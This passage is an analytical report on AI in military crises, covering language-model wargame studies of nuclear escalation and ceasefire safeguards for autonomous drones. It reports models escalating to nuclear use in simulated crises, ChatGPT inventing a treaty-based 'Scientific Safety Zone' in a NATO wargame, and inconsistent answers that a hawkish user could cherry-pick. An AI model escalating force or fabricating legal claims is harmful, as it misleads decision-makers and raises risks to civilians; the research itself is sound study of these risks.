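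The same researcher had found almost the opposite six months earlier. Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, gave five models a single choice in a dispute at sea, on a border or over a trade route. They could negotiate and be sure of gaining half a point of territory or control, match the opponent for an even chance of one point, or escalate for a one-in-four chance of two points. On average, each option was worth half a point:

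1 × 0.5 = 0.5 × 1 = 0.25 × 2 = 0.5

The models chose to escalate once in 720 valid decisions.

Payne tested whether the models followed prospect theory, the finding that people take more risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. They did so in part. In the maritime dispute, they matched the opponent 75% of the time when the prompt described a possible loss, and 45% when it described a possible gain. But they hardly ever chose the riskiest option when territory was at stake. In a sports scenario with the same odds, models whose team was losing chose the riskiest option 86% of the time.

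The models were less cautious when Payne put the border dispute in French. They escalated in 12 of 245 decisions, or about 5%, compared with none in English. That rate is still low, but changing the language should not affect the right answer.

In the 2025 experiment, escalating brought no gain on average and carried a 75% chance of getting nothing. In the nuclear game, a higher rung on the escalation ladder brought more territory. A cautious player would behave very differently in these two settings, so the results do not contradict each other.

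*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a wargame at George Mason University that penalised escalation. In November 2025, 15 defence attachés and senior military representatives from 12 NATO countries played against ChatGPT, which took the role of Russia. In the scenario, Russia had anchored a drilling platform in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. The prompt told the model to weigh Russian priorities against the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home.

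ChatGPT kept the pressure below open conflict and never made a nuclear threat. When Norway tried to board the platform, it blocked the way with armed coastguard ships, complained to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged footage of the incident. Specialists on Russia recognised the methods but found ChatGPT too logical. They expected the real Kremlin to take more sudden risks and use more nuclear rhetoric.

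This was one game with one prompt, and Wolfe attributes some of the restraint to the penalty. The game suggests a danger in using a model to predict an opponent, since a planner who rehearsed a crisis against this version of Russia might conclude that Russia would always stop short of war.

### Prompts, settings and menus

If a penalty can make a model more restrained, a user might get a similar result by asking it for restraint. Elbaum and Panter tested this by rerunning the calm version of the eight-country game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They ran each variation ten times.

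| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | |
| Ask the model to balance its goals against the risk of unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Lower the temperature, a setting for randomness, from 1 to 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Ask the model to think about de-escalation before acting | 2.76 | 57% |

The unmodified model took about six nuclear actions across its ten runs, and the model with the de-escalation prompt took none. Every version still escalated to some extent.

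Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results show that one weak model's behaviour is easy to change, which is encouraging, but a careless or hawkish user could also make it more aggressive. They also did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals, so a country that only offered peace talks would have scored very well even if its neighbours had taken advantage of it. In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was the most restrained player and lost all four that it played against other models.

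Jensen and colleagues, of CSIS and Scale AI, tested how much a model's answers depend on the question. Scale AI sells models for military planning, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about nuclear escalation and the rest about acquiring, preventing or limiting nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the country the model was advising and added sentences that raised the pressure. They gave each of the resulting 9,514 prompts to each of eight models five times.

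In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. The share of answers that chose either nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended only threatening nuclear force. Every model recommended using it in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

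On average, the models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. The difference might be a bias, or it might reflect the countries' actual policies, since some states rely more openly on nuclear threats. Adding sentences that said the state's survival was at stake and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike had a smaller effect, at most about eight percentage points.

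Models often gave different answers to the same escalation prompt. All five of a model's answers agreed only 43% of the time, and in 24% of cases the five included both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations. The most consistent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also recommended nuclear use most often.

The list of options also affected the answers. When the researchers reran some of the prompts with "None of the above" as an extra option, models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers, usually proposing a mixture of the listed actions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. On arms control, where the original choice was whether to cooperate, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, each time proposing cooperation with conditions. A simulation without such an option can make a model look more rigid than it is.

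### Counting games and counting answers

GPT-5.2 was tested in both the benchmark and Payne's nuclear games. It recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its benchmark answers, but reached the rung for nuclear use in every game with a deadline. Alarming sentences probably do not explain the whole gap, because they raised its rate of nuclear threats and use by only about four percentage points in the benchmark.

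Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two players, so each contained about 31 choices. If each choice has a probability *p* of being nuclear, and the choices are independent, the chance of at least one in a game is

1 − (1 − *p*)³¹

This comes to 47% when *p* is 2%, 80% when it is 5%, and 96% when it is 10%. A model that almost always avoids nuclear weapons could therefore still use one in about half of its crises.

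In Payne's figures, 28 choices before the last turn of a game were at or above limited nuclear use. The two choices on each game's last turn add at most 42 more. The total is therefore between 28 and 70 of 658 choices, or roughly 4% to 11%, and some of those were threats. That share is higher than in the benchmark but much lower than 95%.

The rate per game matters more to a real government, because a crisis involves many decisions and a single nuclear strike would be a disaster. But choices in a crisis are not independent, since one side's attack makes the next more likely, and a benchmark of separate questions cannot measure this effect. Drinkall saw a similar pattern in 90 simulated conflicts in which three models chose targets over many turns. The average number of civilian casualties Drinkall assigned to their strikes rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

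| Study | Format | Reward or penalty for escalating | Most forceful behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne, nuclear crises | About 31 linked choices per game | Gains territory | Nuclear-use rung or higher in 95% of games |
| Payne, decisions under risk | One choice of three | No average gain, more risk | Escalation in 1 of 720 decisions |
| Elbaum and Panter | 14 days of linked choices | None built into the rules | About six nuclear actions in ten runs, none with the de-escalation prompt |
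| Jensen and colleagues | One choice of five | None | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Wolfe | Five linked turns | Penalty in the prompt | No nuclear threat in one game |

The studies also used different models, so their results don't show exactly how much each design feature contributed. Running one model through all five formats would be an inexpensive way to find out.

### From a model's advice to a human decision

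None of these studies tested how a model's advice affects a human decision-maker. In Payne's games, the model's choice took effect at once, but an official given the same choice as advice could reject it, ask for alternatives or never read it.

The effect of a model's advice depends on when people follow it. Suppose an official acting alone would use force in 10% of crises, and a model recommends force in 20%, independently of what the official thinks. If the official follows the model in half of all disagreements, they use force in 15% of crises. If they follow it in half of the disagreements where it is more forceful but never where it is more cautious, perhaps for fear of being blamed for ignoring a warning, the figure rises to 19%. If they do the reverse, it falls to 6%. The model is the same in all three cases, so watching it play against another model cannot show whether its advice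 would make war more likely.

These figures are invented, and real advice would depend partly on how the official wrote the prompt. In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) asked GPT-4o mini 64,000 times whether to order a military intervention, on a scale from 0 to 100, while changing the facts in the prompt. The average answer was 35. A high chance of victory raised it by about 23 points and strong public support by about 26, while heavy military or civilian casualties each lowered it by far less. An official who was too confident of winning would overstate the chance of victory in the prompt and might get a recommendation to attack as a result.

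The answers also depend on the model. When Chupilkin tried other models, the average answer ranged from 2 for GPT-4o to 39 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two allies that consulted different models about the same crisis could receive quite different advice, and each might think its own was neutral.

Inconsistent answers also leave room for bias. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, someone who asks five times has a 67% chance of seeing that recommendation at least once. A hawkish adviser could take that answer to a meeting and leave out the others. A careful staff could instead treat the inconsistency as a warning that the question has no clear answer.

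People do catch some errors. In the George Mason game, ChatGPT declared a "Scientific Safety Zone" around the platform, citing a maritime safety treaty. The Latvian attaché pointed out that the treaty does not provide for such zones. The invented legal claim still started a debate among the allies about how to answer it, and the speed of the model's replies added to the pressure on them. The attachés also knew that the text came from an opponent, and they might have checked it less carefully if it had come from their own staff.

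Jensen and colleagues say future research should study people working with models. A direct test could randomly assign officials to face the same crisis alone, with a human adviser or with a model, and vary whether the advice favours force or restraint. Comparing the officials' preferences before and after the advice would show whether they moved towards force or restraint. The experiment would also need to let officials question the model and ask again, since a single fixed recommendation would miss much of how people use models.

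## Pausing, recalling and explaining machines during de-escalation

Leaders cannot ignore a drone that goes on attacking after a ceasefire, as they could a language model's advice. To end the fighting, leaders have to agree to stop, the order has to reach every unit, the units have to obey, and the opponent has to see that they have obeyed. CNAS (2021) cites the Battle of New Orleans as a precedent for autonomous weapons that leaders cannot call back. British and American negotiators signed a peace treaty on 24 December 1814, but the news had to cross the Atlantic by ship, and the two armies fought the battle on 8 January 1815. Britain lost about 2,000 men killed, wounded or captured.

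### From the agreement to the last drone

Uncrewed systems could make an agreement easier to reach, because losing machines instead of people leaves fewer deaths to avenge. AI advice might make it harder if models behave as they did in Payne's nuclear games, where they never offered a concession. CNAS adds that if a government cannot stop all its weapons, this could undermine truce talks and prolong the war.

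A radio order can reach a thousand drones at once, much faster than it could pass down a chain of human commanders. But armies make drones autonomous partly so that the drones can keep operating without a radio link, and a drone without a link will not receive the order.

Software that does receive the order won't keep fighting out of revenge, as soldiers might, but it can malfunction. If 200 drones each have an independent 99% chance of stopping on command, the chance that all of them stop is only 13%. Governments that arrange a ceasefire between large drone forces should therefore expect a few attacks afterwards. India accused Pakistan of breaking the ceasefire of May 2025 within hours, after reports of drones and explosions in Indian-administered Kashmir, but the ceasefire held.

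The opponent judges compliance mainly by the absence of attacks. If ten attacks an hour had been arriving at random times, the chance of a quiet hour would be less than 1 in 20,000, so an hour without attacks would be convincing. If attacks had averaged one every six hours, a quiet hour would happen by luck 85% of the time. A country under attack from swarms can therefore tell quite quickly that the attacks have stopped, but it might be unsure for days if the threat is mines or slow underwater drones.

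### A ceasefire with 60 drones in the air

Suppose a ceasefire takes effect at noon. One side has been launching ten attack drones an hour, and each can fly for six hours. If none has hit anything yet, 60 are in the air, scattered over a wide area and mostly out of contact. The last could attack just before six in the evening. The drones have an average of three hours of flight left, or 180 drone-hours of danger in total.

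Commanders can send a recall signal, but if it reaches only 80% of 60 drones, 12 remain dangerous. The signal may fail because the opponent is jamming the drones' radio links. The opponent then has to switch off its jammers before it knows whether the drones will obey. The opponent could also send a false recall during the war, so the signal needs a secret code.

The American LOCAAS was a small weapon designed after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt for missile launchers. It could fly 70 miles and search 62 square miles for anything that matched its target library. According to CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), the Pentagon never fielded it because leaders worried about mistaken attacks, especially in larger areas or on longer missions. A data link would have let operators intervene, but it would have made the weapon more expensive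 and given the enemy something new to attack.

A built-in time limit can disarm drones without a radio signal. If each drone disarms itself two hours after launch, only 20 are armed at noon, with an average of one hour left, and the danger after noon falls from 180 drone-hours to 20. But the attacker then has only a third as many armed drones over the battlefield. To keep 60 armed, it would have to launch 30 an hour, and the danger after noon would be 60 drone-hours. The limit might also expire just before a drone reached a legitimate target, and a disarmed drone still comes down with explosives inside it.

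Time limits of this kind date back at least to a 1907 treaty on naval mines, which bans unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lose control of them.

A geographic boundary confines the drones to a known area but does not stop them from attacking inside it. After a ceasefire, it helps mainly if their owner tells the opponent where the area is, so that people can stay out until the last drone has landed. The US Navy used a similar precaution with CAPTOR, a deep-water mine that released a torpedo when it detected a hostile submarine. Friendly submarines knew where the minefields were and avoided them. Telling an enemy is riskier, because the enemy learns where the drones are and which areas are safe from them. A boundary can also fail if jamming disrupts a drone's navigation, or if troops have moved since the boundary was programmed.

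| Method | Still dangerous after noon | Drone-hours | Military cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 drones for up to six hours | 180 | None | |
| Recall signal reaching 80% | 12 drones for up to six hours | 36 | A data link that an enemy can attack | Jamming or a false recall |
| Two-hour limit | 20 drones for up to two hours | 20 | Three times as many launches for the same coverage | Expires too early for the mission or too late for the ceasefire |
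| Boundary | 60 drones for up to six hours, in a known area | 180 | The enemy is safe outside it | Navigation errors, or a front line that has moved |
| Recall signal and two-hour limit | 4 drones for up to two hours | 4 | Both of the costs above | Both failures at once |

Leaders could also stop launching at ten o'clock and start the ceasefire at noon, once every two-hour limit has run out. People may die during the delay. The armistice of 1918 took effect about six hours after the delegates signed it, and roughly 2,700 soldiers died that day.

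Designers have to decide what a drone should do when it loses contact. If it stops attacking, an enemy can disarm it by jamming its radio, but if it continues, it may keep fighting during a ceasefire. Under the Pentagon's directive on autonomy, a weapon that can't finish an attack within the time its commander intended should end the attack or ask an operator for further instructions, but this requirement doesn't limit how long that time can be.

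### The honest accident

In March 2022, an Indian BrahMos cruise missile flew from Sirsa into Pakistan and landed near Mian Channu. It hurt nobody, but *Time to Act* (Wallin and Reddie, 2023) recalls fears that Pakistan might respond in kind. Two days later, India called the launch an accident and blamed a technical malfunction. Five months later, it dismissed three air force officers for departing from procedure. Pakistan never retaliated, though it did not get the joint investigation it had asked for.

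Pakistan had good reasons to accept the explanation, even though its details changed. There was only one missile, it carried no warhead, and the two countries were not in a crisis. An autonomous drone that kills soldiers during a crisis would be much harder to explain. Its owner would say that nobody had ordered the attack, but a government that had ordered it could say the same. The opponent may also wonder whether the drone malfunctioned or did what its programmers wanted.

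The victim can update its beliefs by comparing how an honest government and a deliberate attacker would behave. Let *h* be the chance that an honest government would take some step, such as handing over its records, and *d* the chance that a deliberate attacker would take it. After seeing the step, the victim should revise the odds that the attack was an accident:

new odds = old odds × *h*/*d*

Suppose the victim thinks there is a 30% chance that the incident was an accident, or odds of 3 to 7. A bare denial leaves this unchanged, because an honest government and an attacker would both issue one. If 80% of honest governments would take a more demanding step but only 20% of attackers would, seeing that step raises the odds to 12 to 7, or about 63%. A remedy therefore helps only if a liar would find it hard or damaging to copy.

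A drone's logs can record what its sensors detected, what commands it received and which operating mode it was in, giving a more complete account than a human crew's memories. But the owner keeps the logs and could alter them, and showing them to an enemy may reveal how to defeat the drone. The owner could reduce the risk of tampering by regularly giving a neutral body a digital fingerprint of the logs, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. This would show that nobody had altered a log after the incident, but it would not expose a government that had planned its excuse beforehand and fed the drone false data.

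The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline between their leaders in 1963. In 1971 they promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear explosion. Lawfare recommends both agreements as models for incidents involving civilian or military AI. If a country calls after an accidental attack, it can only deny that the attack was intended, though the victim can ask questions. A call before the weapon arrives is far more convincing, because it gives up the surprise that a deliberate attacker would want.

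Hotlines also work only if the other side answers. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) suggests that China treats military contacts as a reward for good American behaviour, which would make them least available when they are most useful. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) says China's statement gave few details, so it is too early to say whether calls on the new channel will be answered.

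If a government announces where its drones will be and how they will behave, any departure from the plan is easier to recognise as a fault. CNAS also recommends a way for an uncrewed system to signal that its owner has lost control of it. Ships already use a similar signal when they cannot manoeuvre, showing two red lights, one above the other. An attacker might misuse such a signal to get a drone close to its target, but would gain very little if everyone agreed that the signal gave others permission to shoot the drone down.

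**Compensation.** In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on Iran Air Flight 655, eight years after the Vincennes shot it down. Money offered that late cannot calm a crisis. Paying is also weak evidence that an attack was a mistake, since a state would also be willing to pay after a deliberate attack if it gained more than it had to pay. After Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship USS Liberty in 1967 and killed 34 of its crew, Israel apologised, said it had mistaken the ship for an Egyptian one and eventually paid about $13 million, but some survivors and former American officials never believed the attack was a mistake.

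The United States did not retaliate for the attack on the Liberty. A government that wants to avoid a war can accept an explanation it only half believes, particularly from a friend, because it gives the government a public reason to hold back. The remedies above are likely to matter most between rivals who both want to stop and need a reason they can give their own citizens. Even perfect logs would probably do little to dissuade a government that is looking for a reason to fight.

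### An incidents agreement for machines

Governments could also try to prevent such accidents. The US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 restricted dangerous manoeuvres and harassment, set out how ships should signal to each other, and required regular meetings between the two navies. Collisions and near-collisions became rarer and less severe but did not end, and in 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea.

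In 2023, a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American Reaper and flew in front of it. According to War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident*, this would have violated the 1972 agreement if the Reaper had been crewed. Extending the agreement to uncrewed aircraft would have made the fighter's actions a clear violation, but probably would not have prevented them. CNAS points out that such agreements help states avoid trouble they do not want, but cannot stop a state that wants to cause it.

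In 2021 CNAS proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement". It would set rules for how autonomous ships and aircraft behave near other countries' forces, and could also include notice of deployments, a hotline, markings that show how autonomous a system is, and areas closed to such systems. The proposal is partly modelled on the old law of naval prizes, which governed warships and privateers that were out of touch with their governments for months.

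Some of these ideas would be hard to put into practice. A ban on autonomous systems would help most in disputed waters, but a government may refuse to keep its drones out in case this weakens its claim. Markings are of little use if they are easy to fake, and many systems switch between levels of autonomy during a mission.

CNAS also suggested that a state could announce that its autonomous ships will fire only if fired on first. If every state did this and meant it, no autonomous ship would start a fight. But a machine has to detect that it has been fired on, and it can get this wrong, as the Patriot computer did in Iraq. Outsiders also cannot verify the rules a machine will follow when it comes under attack, as CNAS itself pointed out three years later.

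A border clash in the Himalayas offers some evidence that simple, visible rules can survive when the rest of an agreement fails. India and China had promised to limit their forces along their disputed border and not to use firearms there. In 2020 their troops fought anyway, and at least 24 soldiers died, but they fought mostly with fists and clubs. Nobody can know how many would have died without the firearms ban, but each side could at least see whether the other was shooting.

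Russia Matters' *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* argues that now is a good time for an incidents agreement, because military AI is mature enough to use but its future form is still uncertain. That uncertainty also gives governments a reason to keep their options open. Perry World House thinks people overstate this obstacle, since armed forces adopt new technology much more slowly than companies develop it.

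Civilian rules may provide a starting point, as they did for earlier naval agreements. In 2026 the International Maritime Organization adopted a safety code for autonomous cargo ships, described in its *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human*. The code took effect on 1 July but is not mandatory and does not cover warships.

### Why software limits are hard to verify

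Arms-control inspectors have usually measured physical things. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) explain in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that inspectors told the missiles apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. American and Soviet experts could check the instrument and agree on what the reading meant.

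No instrument can show inspectors which rules a drone's software follows. Two drones that look identical may follow different rules, and their owner can change those rules with an update after the inspectors leave. A government will not want to show its code to an enemy who might find weaknesses in it. If the drone uses a neural network, even full access would not tell inspectors how it will behave in every situation, because researchers cannot yet prove this by examining a network. Testing helps, but inspectors might not test the situation that matters.

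CNAS therefore recommends agreements about things that other countries can observe. The table gives some of its examples.

| Usually possible to check from outside | Hard to check from outside |
|---|---|
| Position, speed and altitude | Whether a person or software is in control |
| Visible weapons | Whether a weapon is nuclear |
| Markings, lights and radio broadcasts | What the system will do if someone attacks it |
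| Conduct in routine encounters | How its owner would react to losing it |

Physical limits can sometimes replace software limits. An opponent cannot confirm that a long-range drone will disarm itself after two hours, but it can estimate a small electric drone's endurance from its size and battery, and check the estimate against a wreck. After a ceasefire, a government could bring its drone carriers back to port or park its launch trucks in the open, where the opponent can count them by satellite. This would not prove that no drones remained in the field, since small ones are easy to hide.

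Other measures work without inspection because they benefit the state that adopts them. A time limit keeps a government's own drones from restarting a war it wants to end, whether or not the enemy believes the limit exists. A notice about a runaway drone helps the people in its path to avoid or destroy it, and they can check the drone's position for themselves.

### Promises of human control

In November 2024, Biden and Xi promised to keep people in control of the use of nuclear weapons. The promise is one sentence in the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made this statement before.

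A broader promise followed two years later. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that after Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the promise as covering major strikes and notes that neither side has explained how it will work. If it covered every military decision, both countries would already be breaking it whenever a missile-defence system fired in automatic mode.

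Neither promise can be verified, but the nuclear one may not need to be. CNAS argues that states would mostly sign such a pledge because they already intended to keep people in charge, so they would lose little if another state cheated. The exception would be a state that wanted a "dead hand", a system that launches a retaliatory strike automatically, because going without one could make that state more willing to launch on a doubtful warning.

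A government that has promised that a person will approve every major strike cannot blame a machine for an accidental one without admitting that it broke its promise. This gives it a good reason to prevent accidents, but may also tempt it to claim afterwards that an accidental attack was intended. The promise also covers only the decision to attack, so a person who approves a launch may have no way to cancel it an hour later.

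NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* defines fail-safe reviews as independent, periodic reviews meant to make nuclear and related systems as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. The United States completed one in 1992. A country can review its own systems without trusting other countries or admitting foreign inspectors, and preventing an accident removes the need to explain it.

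AI makes these reviews harder. NTI lists three assumptions behind earlier reviews that may no longer hold: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can test the technology adequately. A review would also have to look beyond the launch system, since AI already supports intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting. Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) reports that the head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, said in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission, meaning that it helps to analyse large flows of data. That software might change within months of a reviewer approving it.

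If a government keeps the results of a review secret, the review makes that country safer but does not reassure its rivals. The government could at least announce that the review took place and describe the method, which would let other nuclear powers copy it.

### The decision in Geneva

On 21 November 2026, after more than a decade of discussion, states in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for lethal autonomous weapons. They met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. They agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The agreement leaves open whether the rules will be legally binding.

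The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Russia's objections to the procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled, and the talks ended after four in the morning. A diplomat from a country that favours new laws called the outcome disappointing but said it "could have been much worse".

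The talks are mainly about protecting civilians and keeping people responsible for the use of force, but some of the rules under discussion would also help with ceasefires. A 2023 report from the same forum said states should, where necessary, limit the targets an autonomous weapon can attack and the duration and area of its operation. A binding version of that text would require much the same precautions as in the drone example, though other states would still struggle to check the software.

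Some observers want to move the negotiations to another forum, because any one state can block a decision in the current one. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did this and got a treaty in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China did not join. If those three also stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, it would not bind the countries whose machines are most likely to encounter each other in a nuclear crisis.

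### The military objection

Officers reasonably object that an enemy can exploit all these limits. It can jam a drone that stops when it loses contact, wait for a time limit to expire, keep its forces just outside a boundary, or use a pause to reload and then fire first.

Firing first can matter a great deal at sea. A fleet of eight ships that destroys four of an enemy's ten in a surprise salvo becomes the larger fleet within minutes. CNAS considers such advantages one of the main reasons a US-Chinese incident might escalate quickly, and expects both countries to abandon limits on lethal autonomy in a large war. The law of naval prizes broke down in a similar way in the First World War, because submarines could obey it only by surfacing, where they were easy to sink. This led to unrestricted submarine warfare.

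Careful design can reduce the cost. In the example, the drones take off throughout the day, so their time limits expire one by one and the enemy never gets a moment when all of them are disarmed. A force that pauses its attacks can leave its missile defences on, because an interceptor that hits an incoming missile does not break a ceasefire. (It does if it hits an airliner, so the operators would still need time to check.)

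The objection is much weaker in peacetime, when a drone that turns back at a boundary misses some photographs but does not put a battle at risk. It also has little force against loss-of-control signals, hotlines and fail-safe reviews, which do not require anyone to hold fire.

CNAS would let either side suspend most of its proposed rules at any time, but not the ban on putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles. This makes the rules easier for armed forces to accept, but a government may then suspend them when a crisis begins. CNAS also sees a possible benefit in suspending them, because uncrewed systems can give a government a "half-rung" on the escalation ladder, a way to act without risking lives. Suspension could alarm the other side, much as dispersing missile launchers does, because a government planning an attack would want its drones unrestricted. It would also warn the other side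 and possibly give it a few hours to telephone and ask why.
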